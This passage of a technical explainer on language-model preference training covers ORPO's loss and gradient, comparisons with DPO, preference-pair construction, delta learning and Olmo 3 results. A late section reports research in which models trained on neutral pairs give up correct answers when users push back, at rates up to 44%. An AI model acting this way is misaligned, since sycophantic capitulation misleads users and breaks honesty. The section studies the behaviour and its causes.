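The first term is the SFT loss, averaged over the tokens of the answer instead of summed. The second term has the same form as the DPO loss, but with the log of the odds ratio in place of the margin between implicit rewards. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

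Suppose that P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, and that λ is 0.1.

- The odds are 1 and 0.667, so the odds ratio is 1.5.
- The preference term is −log(1.5 / 2.5) = −log 0.6 = 0.511.
- The SFT term is −log 0.5 = 0.693.
- The total is 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.744.

If both answers become more likely, as in the OPT-350M experiment, with P rising to 0.6 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the SFT term drops to 0.511. The odds ratio is still 1.5, and the total is 0.562. If only the chosen answer rises to 0.6 and the rejected one stays at 0.4, the odds ratio becomes 2.25, the preference term falls to 0.368 and the total is 0.548. SFT alone would give both outcomes the same loss, but ORPO with λ at 0.1 gives the second a slightly lower one.

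### The gradient

The gradient of the preference term takes two steps to derive. The log-odds are log P − log(1 − P), and their slope with respect to log P is 1 / (1 − P). The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), which for z = log OR equals −1 / (1 + OR). Writing δ for 1 / (1 + OR) and L_OR for the preference term without λ gives

∇L_OR = − δ · (∇ log P(y_w | x) / (1 − P(y_w | x)) − ∇ log P(y_l | x) / (1 − P(y_l | x)))

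(The paper prints this formula without the leading minus sign. Anyone who copied it into training code and stepped against it would push the chosen answer down.)

The factor δ plays the same role as w in DPO, so pairs contribute less to the preference term as the model ranks them better. However, w starts at 0.5 for every pair, while the starting value of δ depends on how the untrained model ranks the pair. In the example, δ starts at 0.4.

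The factor 1 / (1 − P) has no counterpart in DPO. It is about 1.1 when P is 0.1, 2 when P is 0.5 and 10 when P is 0.9. According to the paper, the factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but the factor is actually larger when the likelihood is high. The paper's next sentence, which describes adaptation to the chosen answers speeding up as their likelihood increases, agrees with the formula.

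For a one-token answer, the SFT gradient on the token's score shrinks in proportion to 1 − P as the model becomes more confident in that token. The factor divides by 1 − P, which cancels this shrinkage exactly, so confidence alone does not weaken the preference term. For the same reason, the preference term pushes hardest against rejected answers to which the model assigns high probability.

With the SFT term included, the whole gradient is

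∇L_ORPO = − (1 + λδ / (1 − P(y_w | x))) · ∇ log P(y_w | x) + (λδ / (1 − P(y_l | x))) · ∇ log P(y_l | x)

In the example, the weight on raising the chosen answer is 1.08 and the weight on lowering the rejected answer is 0.067, a ratio of 16 to 1. With λ = 1, the ratio is 2.7 to 1. The weight on lowering the rejected answer can even be the larger of the two. If λ = 1 and P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.8 for the rejected one, the weight on raising the chosen answer is 2.6 and the weight on lowering the rejected answer is 4.

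### Why odds instead of probabilities

One could build the same loss from the ratio of the two P values, but Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress the rejected answers too strongly. They drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and found that the log odds ratio spreads over a much wider range than the log probability ratio. With the odds ratio, the model therefore needs a smaller change in the probabilities to reach a given log-ratio, and so a given loss.

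If the chosen answer has a P of 0.8 and the target log-ratio is 2, the rejected answer's P must fall to 0.11 when the ratio uses probabilities, but only to 0.35 when it uses odds. The choice makes little difference when P is low. For a chosen answer with a P of 0.1, the two targets are 0.014 and 0.015.

In training on UltraFeedback with the probability ratio in place of the odds ratio and all other settings the same, the average log-probability of the rejected answers quickly fell below −4, which is less than 2% per token. With the odds ratio, it fell that low only once the model had begun to overfit. Pushing it this low is most dangerous in a combined loss, because the model is still learning to write this kind of answer, and good answers often need the same tokens as rejected ones.

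The argument is partly about scale, though. Multiplying the log probability ratio by a number above 1 would widen its range as well, and the simulation tried multipliers of only 0.2 and 1. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, made the connection precise. When the chosen answer has the higher P, the preference term is never larger than

− log σ((log P(y_w | x) − log P(y_l | x)) / (1 − P(y_l | x)))

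and the two are nearly equal when the P values are close. In the worked example this bound is 0.524, against a true value of 0.511. ORPO's preference term is thus close to a DPO loss without a reference model, with averaged log-probabilities and with a β that differs from pair to pair. That β is 1.7 if the rejected answer has a P of 0.4 and 5 if it has a P of 0.8.

### What length normalization changes

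If the log-probability were not divided by the answer's length, using odds instead of probability would make almost no difference. A 200-token answer may have a log-probability of −45, which makes 1 − P practically 1 and the odds practically equal to P. Averaging over the tokens keeps P in the range where the two differ. However, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, P is then no longer the probability of any particular outcome. Hong and colleagues explain odds of k as meaning that the model is k times as likely to write the answer as not to write it, but that would be true only if P were the answer's full probability.

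Averaging also changes how length affects the comparison. If every token has probability 0.8, answers of 100 and 200 tokens have log-probabilities of −22 and −45 but the same P. In the gradient, each token of the longer answer counts half as much as a token of the shorter one. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, and models trained with it tend to write longer answers than those in their training pairs. When Zhao, Winata and colleagues added length normalization to DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers became about 10% shorter on average and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 41.9% to 44.3%.

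### What goes missing with the reference model

Dropping the reference model saves memory and, by Hong and colleagues' count, half the forward passes. It also removes three things that DPO has.

ORPO's odds ratio is not derived from the RLHF objective, which combines a reward with a KL penalty. An ORPO model therefore has no implicit reward in DPO's sense, and λ does not set the strength of a penalty for moving away from a starting point.

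The ORPO loss also doesn't measure how far the model moves from its starting point. The SFT term constrains the model, but it keeps the model close to the chosen answers rather than to its own earlier behavior. This suits a pretrained model, which has no assistant behavior worth preserving. If a model already answers better than the dataset does, the SFT term trains it toward worse answers. The only other limit on how far the model moves is the size and number of the updates.

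Third, ORPO has no baseline for each pair. Some good answers are hard to predict because they contain rare names or unusual phrasing. DPO measures only how much the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one since training began, so a low starting probability does not count against the chosen answer. ORPO compares the current likelihoods, so a pair whose chosen answer is less predictable than the rejected one gets a larger weight from the start, whether or not the model has anything to learn from it.

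ORPO's log odds ratio is easier to interpret than DPO's margin, because a positive value means that the chosen answer is more likely per token than the rejected one. A positive margin in DPO does not guarantee this.

### The effect of λ

The pair from the DPO example shows that whether likelihood displacement lowers the ORPO loss depends on λ. We assume both answers are 100 tokens long and compute the loss for the same three states: the start; outcome A, in which the chosen answer becomes more probable; and outcome B, in which both answers become less probable.

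| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | DPO loss (β = 0.1) | ORPO loss (λ = 0.1) | ORPO loss (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 0.693 | 0.472 | 1.125 |
| Outcome A | −35 | −43 | 0.313 | 0.408 | 0.927 |
| Outcome B | −42 | −50 | 0.313 | 0.479 | 1.010 |

Unlike DPO, ORPO gives outcome A a lower loss than outcome B at both values of λ. With λ = 0.1, outcome B has a higher loss than the starting model, but with λ = 1 it has a lower one, because the wider gap reduces the loss more than the lost likelihood raises it.

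Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ. At 0.1, the chosen answers became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely while the gap between them widened. An SFT term in the loss therefore does not always prevent displacement. When OPT-350M was trained on HH-RLHF, also at λ = 1.0, its chosen answers stayed about as likely as plain SFT made them, so the outcome also depends on the model and data.

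On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades, the Mistral model trained with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.1 at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where answers are right or wrong. It did better at roleplay, the humanities, and science and engineering. The main models used small values of λ: 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). The peak learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁶, close to a usual rate for SFT and eight times the original default for DPO.

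Some training code calls ORPO's λ "beta", although it is unrelated to DPO's β, so anyone reading settings from someone else's run should check which parameter the name refers to.

### The results of 2024

The main result came from AlpacaEval 2. Mistral-ORPO-β, a Mistral-7B model trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone, won 12.20% of comparisons with GPT-4. Zephyr β, built from the same base with SFT and then DPO, won 10.99%. These are raw win rates, not adjusted for length. Each figure is uncertain by about one point, so the lead could be chance. Part of the lead also came from better data, because Mistral-ORPO-β used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-α, trained on the ordinary version, won 11.33%.

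This result is still notable because ORPO uses one training stage, while Zephyr needed an SFT stage with about 200,000 extra conversations and then a second stage. It shows that ORPO can turn a pretrained model into a competitive chat model, but not that ORPO is better than DPO.

The paper bases that claim on its own DPO runs, which were weak. With Phi-2, SFT alone won 0.11% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, SFT followed by DPO won 0.78%, and ORPO won 6.35%. With Llama-2-7B, ORPO reached 9.44%, but both the SFT model and the model trained with SFT and DPO wrote answers that the team could not evaluate. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that ORPO can learn quickly from limited data. A fault in the baseline runs seems at least as likely, since SFT on the chosen answers of UltraFeedback normally produces a model that a judge can grade. Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.7%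 after the same kind of SFT.

The DPO settings were also fixed in advance, with a β of 0.1 throughout and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best DPO settings on the same dataset with newer models and found a β between 0.003 and 0.01 and learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. ORPO could train for up to ten passes through the data and DPO for three. More passes may not have helped DPO, because its held-out loss usually began to rise in the third.

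A second set of comparisons used small OPT models, with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that ORPO won.

| Model | Against DPO, HH-RLHF | Against DPO, UltraFeedback | Against SFT, HH-RLHF | Against PPO, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7 | 48.8 | 84.0 | 66.1 |
| OPT-350M | 49.4 | 50.5 | 82.7 | 79.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9 | 57.8 | 78.0 | 65.9 |

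ORPO clearly beat SFT. It lost to DPO at the smallest model size, tied at the middle one and won at the largest. Hong and colleagues see a trend with scale, but three sizes with a single DPO setting aren't enough to tell whether ORPO's advantage grows with model size or that DPO setting suits larger models less well. PPO was trained against a smaller reward model than the one used to evaluate it, so part of its deficit may reflect disagreement between the two reward models.

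The ORPO models also gave more similar answers to the same prompt than the DPO models did. The team sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in content. Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.89 for the ORPO version of Phi-2 and 0.80 for the DPO version. For Llama-2 the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. Answers to different prompts were less similar after ORPO than after DPO (0.52 against 0.60 for Phi-2), which the team interprets as a sign that ORPO's answers are more specific to the instruction. Neither DPO model worked well, so these results are weak evidence of how ORPO compares with a good DPO model. Low variety per prompt would matter to anyone who plans to sample new pairs from an ORPO model, because the answers in each pair would tend to be similar.

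### ORPO after a separate SFT stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, ran the most careful comparison so far. They questioned the central design choice of ORPO, the merging of SFT and preference training. Their reason was algebraic. The preference term can be written as

− log σ(log OR) = − log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log(P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w))

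with P_w and P_l for the two likelihoods. The SFT loss, −log P_w, already appears on the right, so adding it a second time might be redundant. The algebra alone does not settle this, because the last term can offset the first. In the worked example the two are 0.693 and −0.693 and cancel completely. It took an experiment to show whether the preference term could do without the other.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback in several ways. In the table, "after SFT" means that the model first went through one pass of SFT on the chosen answers of the same dataset, so the two-stage versions used no additional data. ArenaHard is a benchmark of harder prompts, also judged by a language model. Both columns are win rates in percent, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

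| Starting model | Training on the pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | ORPO with its SFT term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| After SFT | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| After SFT | ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO as published scored 14.8%, much better than SFT alone at 6.7% but far below DPO. Moving the SFT term into a separate stage closed the gap. The team had also tuned the one-stage version, trying several learning rates, one or two passes and four values of λ. The best λ was 1.0, well above what Hong and colleagues used. This may be because AlpacaEval consists largely of open-ended requests, on which a high λ had helped in the MT-Bench results above.

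The SFT term itself appears to limit the model's performance once the model has learned to answer. Adding an SFT term to DPO also lowered win rates on this dataset. The learning rate may contribute, since a combined loss has to use a single rate and SFT works best at a much higher one than preference training does. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the second row starts from an SFT model and uses a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and it still scores 13.4%.

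The team also added a scale, β, inside the preference term, making it −log σ(β · log OR). λ sets the weight of the whole term, while β sets how large the odds ratio must become before a pair has little effect on training. With β below 1, pairs keep affecting training for longer. The original loss corresponds to β = 1, but the best values were between 0.2 and 0.7. On Llama-3.1-8B, tuning β added 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.

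With both changes, and with SFT on UltraChat, a separate dataset of about 208,000 conversations, ORPO performed about as well as the best alternatives. On ArenaHard, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.9% with ORPO, 19.0% with DPO and 21.5% with SimPO, another method without a reference model. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, ORPO won 90.2% of comparisons and DPO 91.2%. Whether the loss used odds or the ratio to a reference model made no consistent difference across the methods and models the team tried. On moderately difficult tasks, performance did depend on whether the loss compared the two answers with each other, as DPO and ORPO do, or pushed each towards its own target.

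So the preference term works, but the version of ORPO that matches DPO needs a separate SFT stage, which removes ORPO's main attraction of training in a single stage. It still needs no reference model, though this becomes a disadvantage when the SFT stage uses very little data. After SFT on 5 to 10% of UltraChat, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 examples, every method reached at least 95% of its score with the full dataset. Below 5%, DPO and one other method with a reference model did better than ORPO. A reference model evidently helps most when the starting model is still weak.

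### ORPO on a model that is already a chat model

Many developers start not from a pretrained model but from a finished chat model. Zhao, Winata and colleagues tested this case with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became the pair. After one pass of training, the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

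| Training | Reference model | SFT term | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.9 |
| ORPO | No | Yes | 22.9 |
| CPO | No | Yes | 31.9 |
| DPO | Yes | No | 38.0 |
| SimPO | No | No | 48.0 |

ORPO left the model's performance unchanged. The lack of a reference model cannot be the cause, because SimPO has none either and ranked first. Like ORPO, SimPO averages over tokens, but it has no SFT term, and it includes a scale that the developer tunes and a fixed margin by which the chosen answer should lead. CPO, the other method with an SFT term, ranked second to last. In a separate test, the win rate fell by 4.4 points when the team added an SFT term to length-normalized DPO.

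The chosen answers here were the model's own, so ORPO was not training it to imitate a worse writer. But SFT on text that a model already tends to produce teaches it little, and the SFT term dominates the update when λ is small. The paper lists no settings for its ORPO run, and a larger λ might have moved the model further. The result is therefore better evidence about ORPO with ordinary settings than about the best it can do.

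*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi et al., 2025) also found no gain from ORPO. The paper studied racial bias, in particular whether preference training changes the traits that a model associates with speakers of African American English. No method changed these hidden associations much. The researchers also scored 1,000 answers from each model with two reward models to check quality. Llama 3 8B scored 0.062 on the first before training, 0.071 after DPO on HH-RLHF and 0.062 after ORPO. On the second, DPO raised the score from −6.84 to −6.32 and ORPO lowered it to −7.00.

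This is weak evidence against ORPO. The ORPO run used a learning rate ten times that of the DPO run and batches of only two pairs, and the team acknowledges that its settings may not have been optimal. The team trained only a small set of added weights, using LoRA, and started from the pretrained model without SFT. An online RL method in the same experiment did no better than ORPO on the second reward model, which suggests that the set-up hurt the performance of more than one method.

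Outside chat, the make-up of the data can affect a comparison as much as the loss does. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) compares DPO, ORPO and a third preference method on classifying texts about mental health, and warns that such methods can be highly sensitive to the number of examples in each class. It therefore tests rebalanced data separately from changes to the training settings, so that a gain from better-balanced classes is not mistaken for a gain from the method.

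## Building the preference pairs

DPO, like the preference term in ORPO, can learn only from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. The developer wants some of these differences, such as better reasoning, but introduces others without noticing, such as greater length or the habits of the model that wrote the chosen answers. Both kinds depend on the prompts, the models that write the answers, the judge, the rule for picking a pair and the filters.

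### Prompts and answers

Prompts usually come from the SFT data, with more added from public preference datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two preference datasets built this way. The one for the Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, has 200,000 prompts. The one for the Instruct models, which answer directly, has about 260,000.

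The subject of a prompt does not reliably predict which skills its preference pair will improve. When the Olmo team increased the share of coding prompts, scores on coding tests fell. Adding pairs also stopped helping beyond a point that varied by task, and further training then lowered the scores. The team therefore tuned dataset size along with the learning rate.

The answers can come from the policy itself, a pool of other models, or a fixed pair of models. A pool gives varied answers, and Tülu 3 used one that included models with 70 billion parameters or more. The policy's own answers are on-policy, but they tend to become more alike as the policy improves, which matters most in repeated rounds.

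### Judging the answers and picking two

In the Tülu 3 recipe, GPT-4o scored the answers to 271,000 prompts, which cost roughly $10,000. A much cheaper method is to always prefer the answer from the larger of two models in the same family. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on answers from the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 model. The rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. DPO did about equally well with either set of labels, averaging 63.4 on eleven benchmarks with the size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels.

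When a judge has scored several answers, the highest-scoring one normally becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer is harder to choose. Suppose the scores are 4.8, 4.7, 4.5 and 2.1. Taking the runner-up gives a gap of 0.1, which may only be noise in the judge's scoring. Picking at random among the three lower answers gives an average gap of about 1.0, and taking the worst gives 2.7.

The Olmo team found that this choice could decide whether the data helped at all. It first updated an older recipe with a better judge, GPT-4.1, and a newer pool of models. The new pairs were no better than the old ones and sometimes worse, probably because nearly every model in the pool now wrote good answers. The team then included answers from weaker models in every set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. These pairs clearly outperformed the older dataset.

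Picking the highest- and lowest-scored answers also selects for the judge's errors. The top answer out of many may be one that the judge scored too high.

When answers can be checked automatically, a developer can pair a right answer with a wrong one, provided the samples include at least one of each. If the model solves a problem with probability p, then n samples include both kinds with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight samples, that is 99% for p = 0.5 but only 34% for p = 0.05 or p = 0.95, so very easy and very hard problems produce few pairs. The check also can't rank two right answers, and it will accept right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

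### What to filter out

The Olmo team removed chosen answers that named another developer's model as their author or dealt with irrelevant topics, such as requests to generate images. It left the rejected answers unfiltered, since mistakes there may provide a useful contrast. In multi-turn conversations, the chosen and rejected versions differed only in the last turn, so it was clear which reply was being judged.

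Judges tend to prefer longer answers and larger models tend to write them, so both ways of labelling teach the policy to write long answers. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team therefore added a separate filter that kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics tests, where longer answers help, but the team's own testers almost always preferred the shorter answers. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on length-filtered pairs was also stronger after RL.

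### Delta learning

The Olmo team's experience with its judged pairs fits Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis, which is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are worse than what it already writes. Preference training on the pair would then improve the model, even though SFT on the better answer would harm it.

To test this, Geng and colleagues removed all answers from UltraFeedback that came from models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

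A second experiment used an easily counted quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO with three-heading answers preferred to two-heading ones, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. DPO had trained the model to write more headings, and nothing in the pairs set an upper limit.

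Geng and colleagues also prove a simple case. Let the student and two teachers be linear classifiers, each a vector of length 1 that answers yes or no depending on which side of a plane the input falls. A classifier's accuracy then depends only on the cosine of its angle to the true vector. Say the cosines are 0.8 for the student, 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one, which means that they are right about 80%, 60% and 53% of the time. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves it, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' vectors. The part of this difference that points towards the truth is

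0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

The useful part of the difference between the teachers is positive even though both are worse than the student. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. These are nearly at right angles to the student's own errors in a space with many dimensions, so they do little damage at first, but with too much training the student fits them as well. The useful part also shrinks as the student improves, because in the proof it is multiplied by one minus the square of the student's cosine, here 0.36.

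The full-scale experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which had an average score of 57.2. DPO on pairs that preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from the 1.5B version raised the average to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which used answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0.

When the team trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, gains grew with the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, up to a gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B version made the student worse than it was before training. In those runs, both answers were far better than what the student could write, and the probabilities of both fell, so training may have suppressed good behavior. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but only up to the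 student's own level.

### The Olmo 3 pairs

Olmo 3 applied delta learning to models that reason at length. Too few open models of this type existed to form a varied pool, so Qwen3-32B wrote all the chosen answers for the Think models and Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones.

A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 after SFT. Further SFT on the Qwen3-32B answers lowered its score on every benchmark and cut the average to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B itself averaged 83.2. The Olmo team suspects that these answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from in SFT, but did not test this. DPO on the pairs raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. It also raised the share of competition problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it did more than make existing abilities more reliable.

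The table gives scores after SFT and after DPO for the released models. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as word limits, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The Instruct models were trained on a mixture of Qwen3 pairs, GPT-judged pairs and multi-turn conversations.

| Benchmark | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
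|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 | 7.2 → 20.4 | 8.2 → 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 |

The gains were largest in mathematics and chat, and in programming for three of the four models. Instruction following got worse in both Think models. For the Instruct models, *Olmo 3* reports that Qwen3 pairs and GPT-judged pairs improved different skills, and that combining them worked better than using either alone.

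### When two models write every answer

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results with a fixed pair of models in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started from the preference dataset of OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the answers and a language model judged them, and regenerated the answers with various pairs of models from the same family. Training on the original data raised the SFT model's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the regenerated datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The original data also raised the average of all six other models, while preference pairs generated by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B lowered it for three of them.

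Their explanation is that the policy learns to recognise who wrote an answer. Take any stylistic feature, such as bullet points, and let p_c and p_r be the shares of answers in which the chosen and the rejected model use it. Someone who looks only at this feature can guess the label with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If the chosen model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%, picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen answer 80% of the time. More data from the same two models does not reduce this. The difference can also be hard to see in the dataset as a whole if the chosen model uses bullet points more often than the rejected model in mathematics but less often in code. When the answers come from many models and a judge ranks them, the same habit appears sometimes in chosen answers and sometimes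 in rejected ones.

The training curves fit this account. Policies ranked the single-pair data correctly more often than the judged data, by a margin of about 27%, yet did worse on benchmarks. This is not conclusive, because the new answers may have differed more in real quality, which would make them easier to rank. A more direct test split the writing among nine models, still without a judge. Compared with the average single pair, this raised the gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B. A third model improved less, and a fourth did not improve.

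The results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data on both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Geng and colleagues made those comparisons with their best pair of models, whereas Curci and colleagues averaged over several pairs. The students also differed, since most in the newer study were finished chat models. A developer who uses a single pair of models should at least compare it with a second one.

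### The same pairs in a mixture-of-experts model

A disappointing result can have causes other than bad pairs. Instella-MoE, an open model from AMD, is a mixture of experts. A router sends each token to 6 of its 64 small sub-networks, so only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters are active at a time. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026) trained it with DPO on 150,000 of the Olmo 3 Think pairs, and its accuracy dropped below that of the SFT model. The same recipe caused no such drop in an ordinary model.

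The team traced the problem to load balancing, which uses an extra loss term and regular router adjustments to spread tokens about evenly across the experts. They had set the strength of the balancing for pretraining and SFT, but DPO used a learning rate of only 8 × 10⁻⁸. With balancing on, 54% of tokens had a different first-choice expert after DPO than before. Turning it off reduced this to 5%, and the average score rose from 71.6 to 72.7.

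Even then, the IFEval score fell from 81.5 to 77.1. The Olmo Think models, which have no router, also scored lower on IFEval after DPO, so the decline probably comes from the preference pairs rather than the routing.

### How neutral pairs made a model sycophantic

The most troubling side effect of the Olmo 3 pairs is sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After the model answered, the user responded with one of eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

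Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave in to users' challenges 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RL. The rate increased only when the challenge named no alternative answer. When the user insisted on a particular wrong answer, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, and DPO made little difference.

Blank and colleagues then trained the SFT model again on parts of the data and with other methods. The 260,000 pairs included about 125,000 Qwen3 pairs and about 125,000 GPT-judged pairs.

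| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6 |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs | 21.1 |
| DPO on Qwen3 pairs | 38.1 |
| DPO on Qwen3 pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3 |
| ORPO | 44.1 |

(For DPO on the Qwen3 pairs, the paper's main text gives 35% instead of 38.1%.)

Five other preference methods produced rates between 32% and 45%, so the effect is not specific to DPO. It also appeared in a second model, Tülu 3 8B. The model's official DPO stage, which used judged answers from many models, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the team regenerated the answers with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

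The pairs don't appear to favor sycophantic answers. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. In a language model's ratings of all the pairs, agreement with the user's stated view was about equally rare in chosen and rejected answers. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

The explanation follows from the way DPO treats such data. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. Given one answer from each, the odds that C wrote y₁ and R wrote y₂, and not the other way round, are

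(p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)) ÷ (p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward log(p_C / p_R). Inserting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x))^(1/β)

The ideal policy therefore does more of whatever C does more often than R, including behavior unrelated to quality. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20. The student gave in much more often than either, much as the model in the heading experiment overshot its examples.

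Across 15 pairs of source models, the logarithm of this ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). It does not explain why, with Qwen3-32B as the chosen model, the student's rate was 15.8% when Qwen3-14B wrote the rejected answers but 29.8% when Qwen3-4B did, even though the 4B model was slightly more sycophantic. The formula also does not explain why a difference between the source models should carry over to challenges that rarely occur in the training prompts.

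Blank and colleagues used a method that compares the model's internal activations before and after DPO to find the pairs behind a change in behavior. Dropping 60,000 pairs this way had little effect, although in earlier work on a different fault, dropping the 30,000 pairs the method ranked highest had removed 63% of the problem. The signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Training on 10,000 random Qwen3 pairs raised the rate only to 14.3%, while 50,000 raised it to 27.3% and 100,000 to 33.0%.

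The suggested remedy is to choose source models with similar rates of sycophancy, in practice by having a judge select from a large pool. The Tülu 3 result supports this, but the GPT-judged half of the Olmo data still raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.1%, perhaps because better models win more comparisons and also tend to be more sycophantic. Reversing the labels doesn't solve the problem because it teaches the student to write like the weaker model. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in larger models and ordinary conversations is unknown.

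### Checking a dataset before training

Four checks catch most of the problems above, and they cost little compared with a training run.

1. **Length difference.** Count how often the chosen answer is longer, and by how much, separately for each type of prompt. In the judged OLMo 2 data, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B as the writers, the figures were 82% and 510. Equal lengths are not enough, though. Answers from OLMo 2 7B and 1B had a median difference of zero and still made poor training data.

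2. **Near-duplicates.** Look for pairs whose two answers are nearly the same, since these can cause likelihood displacement. Comparing the wording is not enough, so label each answer by its outcome, such as refusing or complying, and check how many pairs contain both. Search for repeated prompts and test questions as well.

3. **Label noise.** Have a second judge, or a person, compare a few hundred pairs without seeing the labels, with the answers in random order. If a share ε of otherwise similar pairs has the wrong label, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.4 for 20% noise and 0.4 for 40%. Random errors thus weaken the signal but leave its direction intact. Read the disagreements to see whether they have something in common, because a judge that always favors confident answers will teach confidence.

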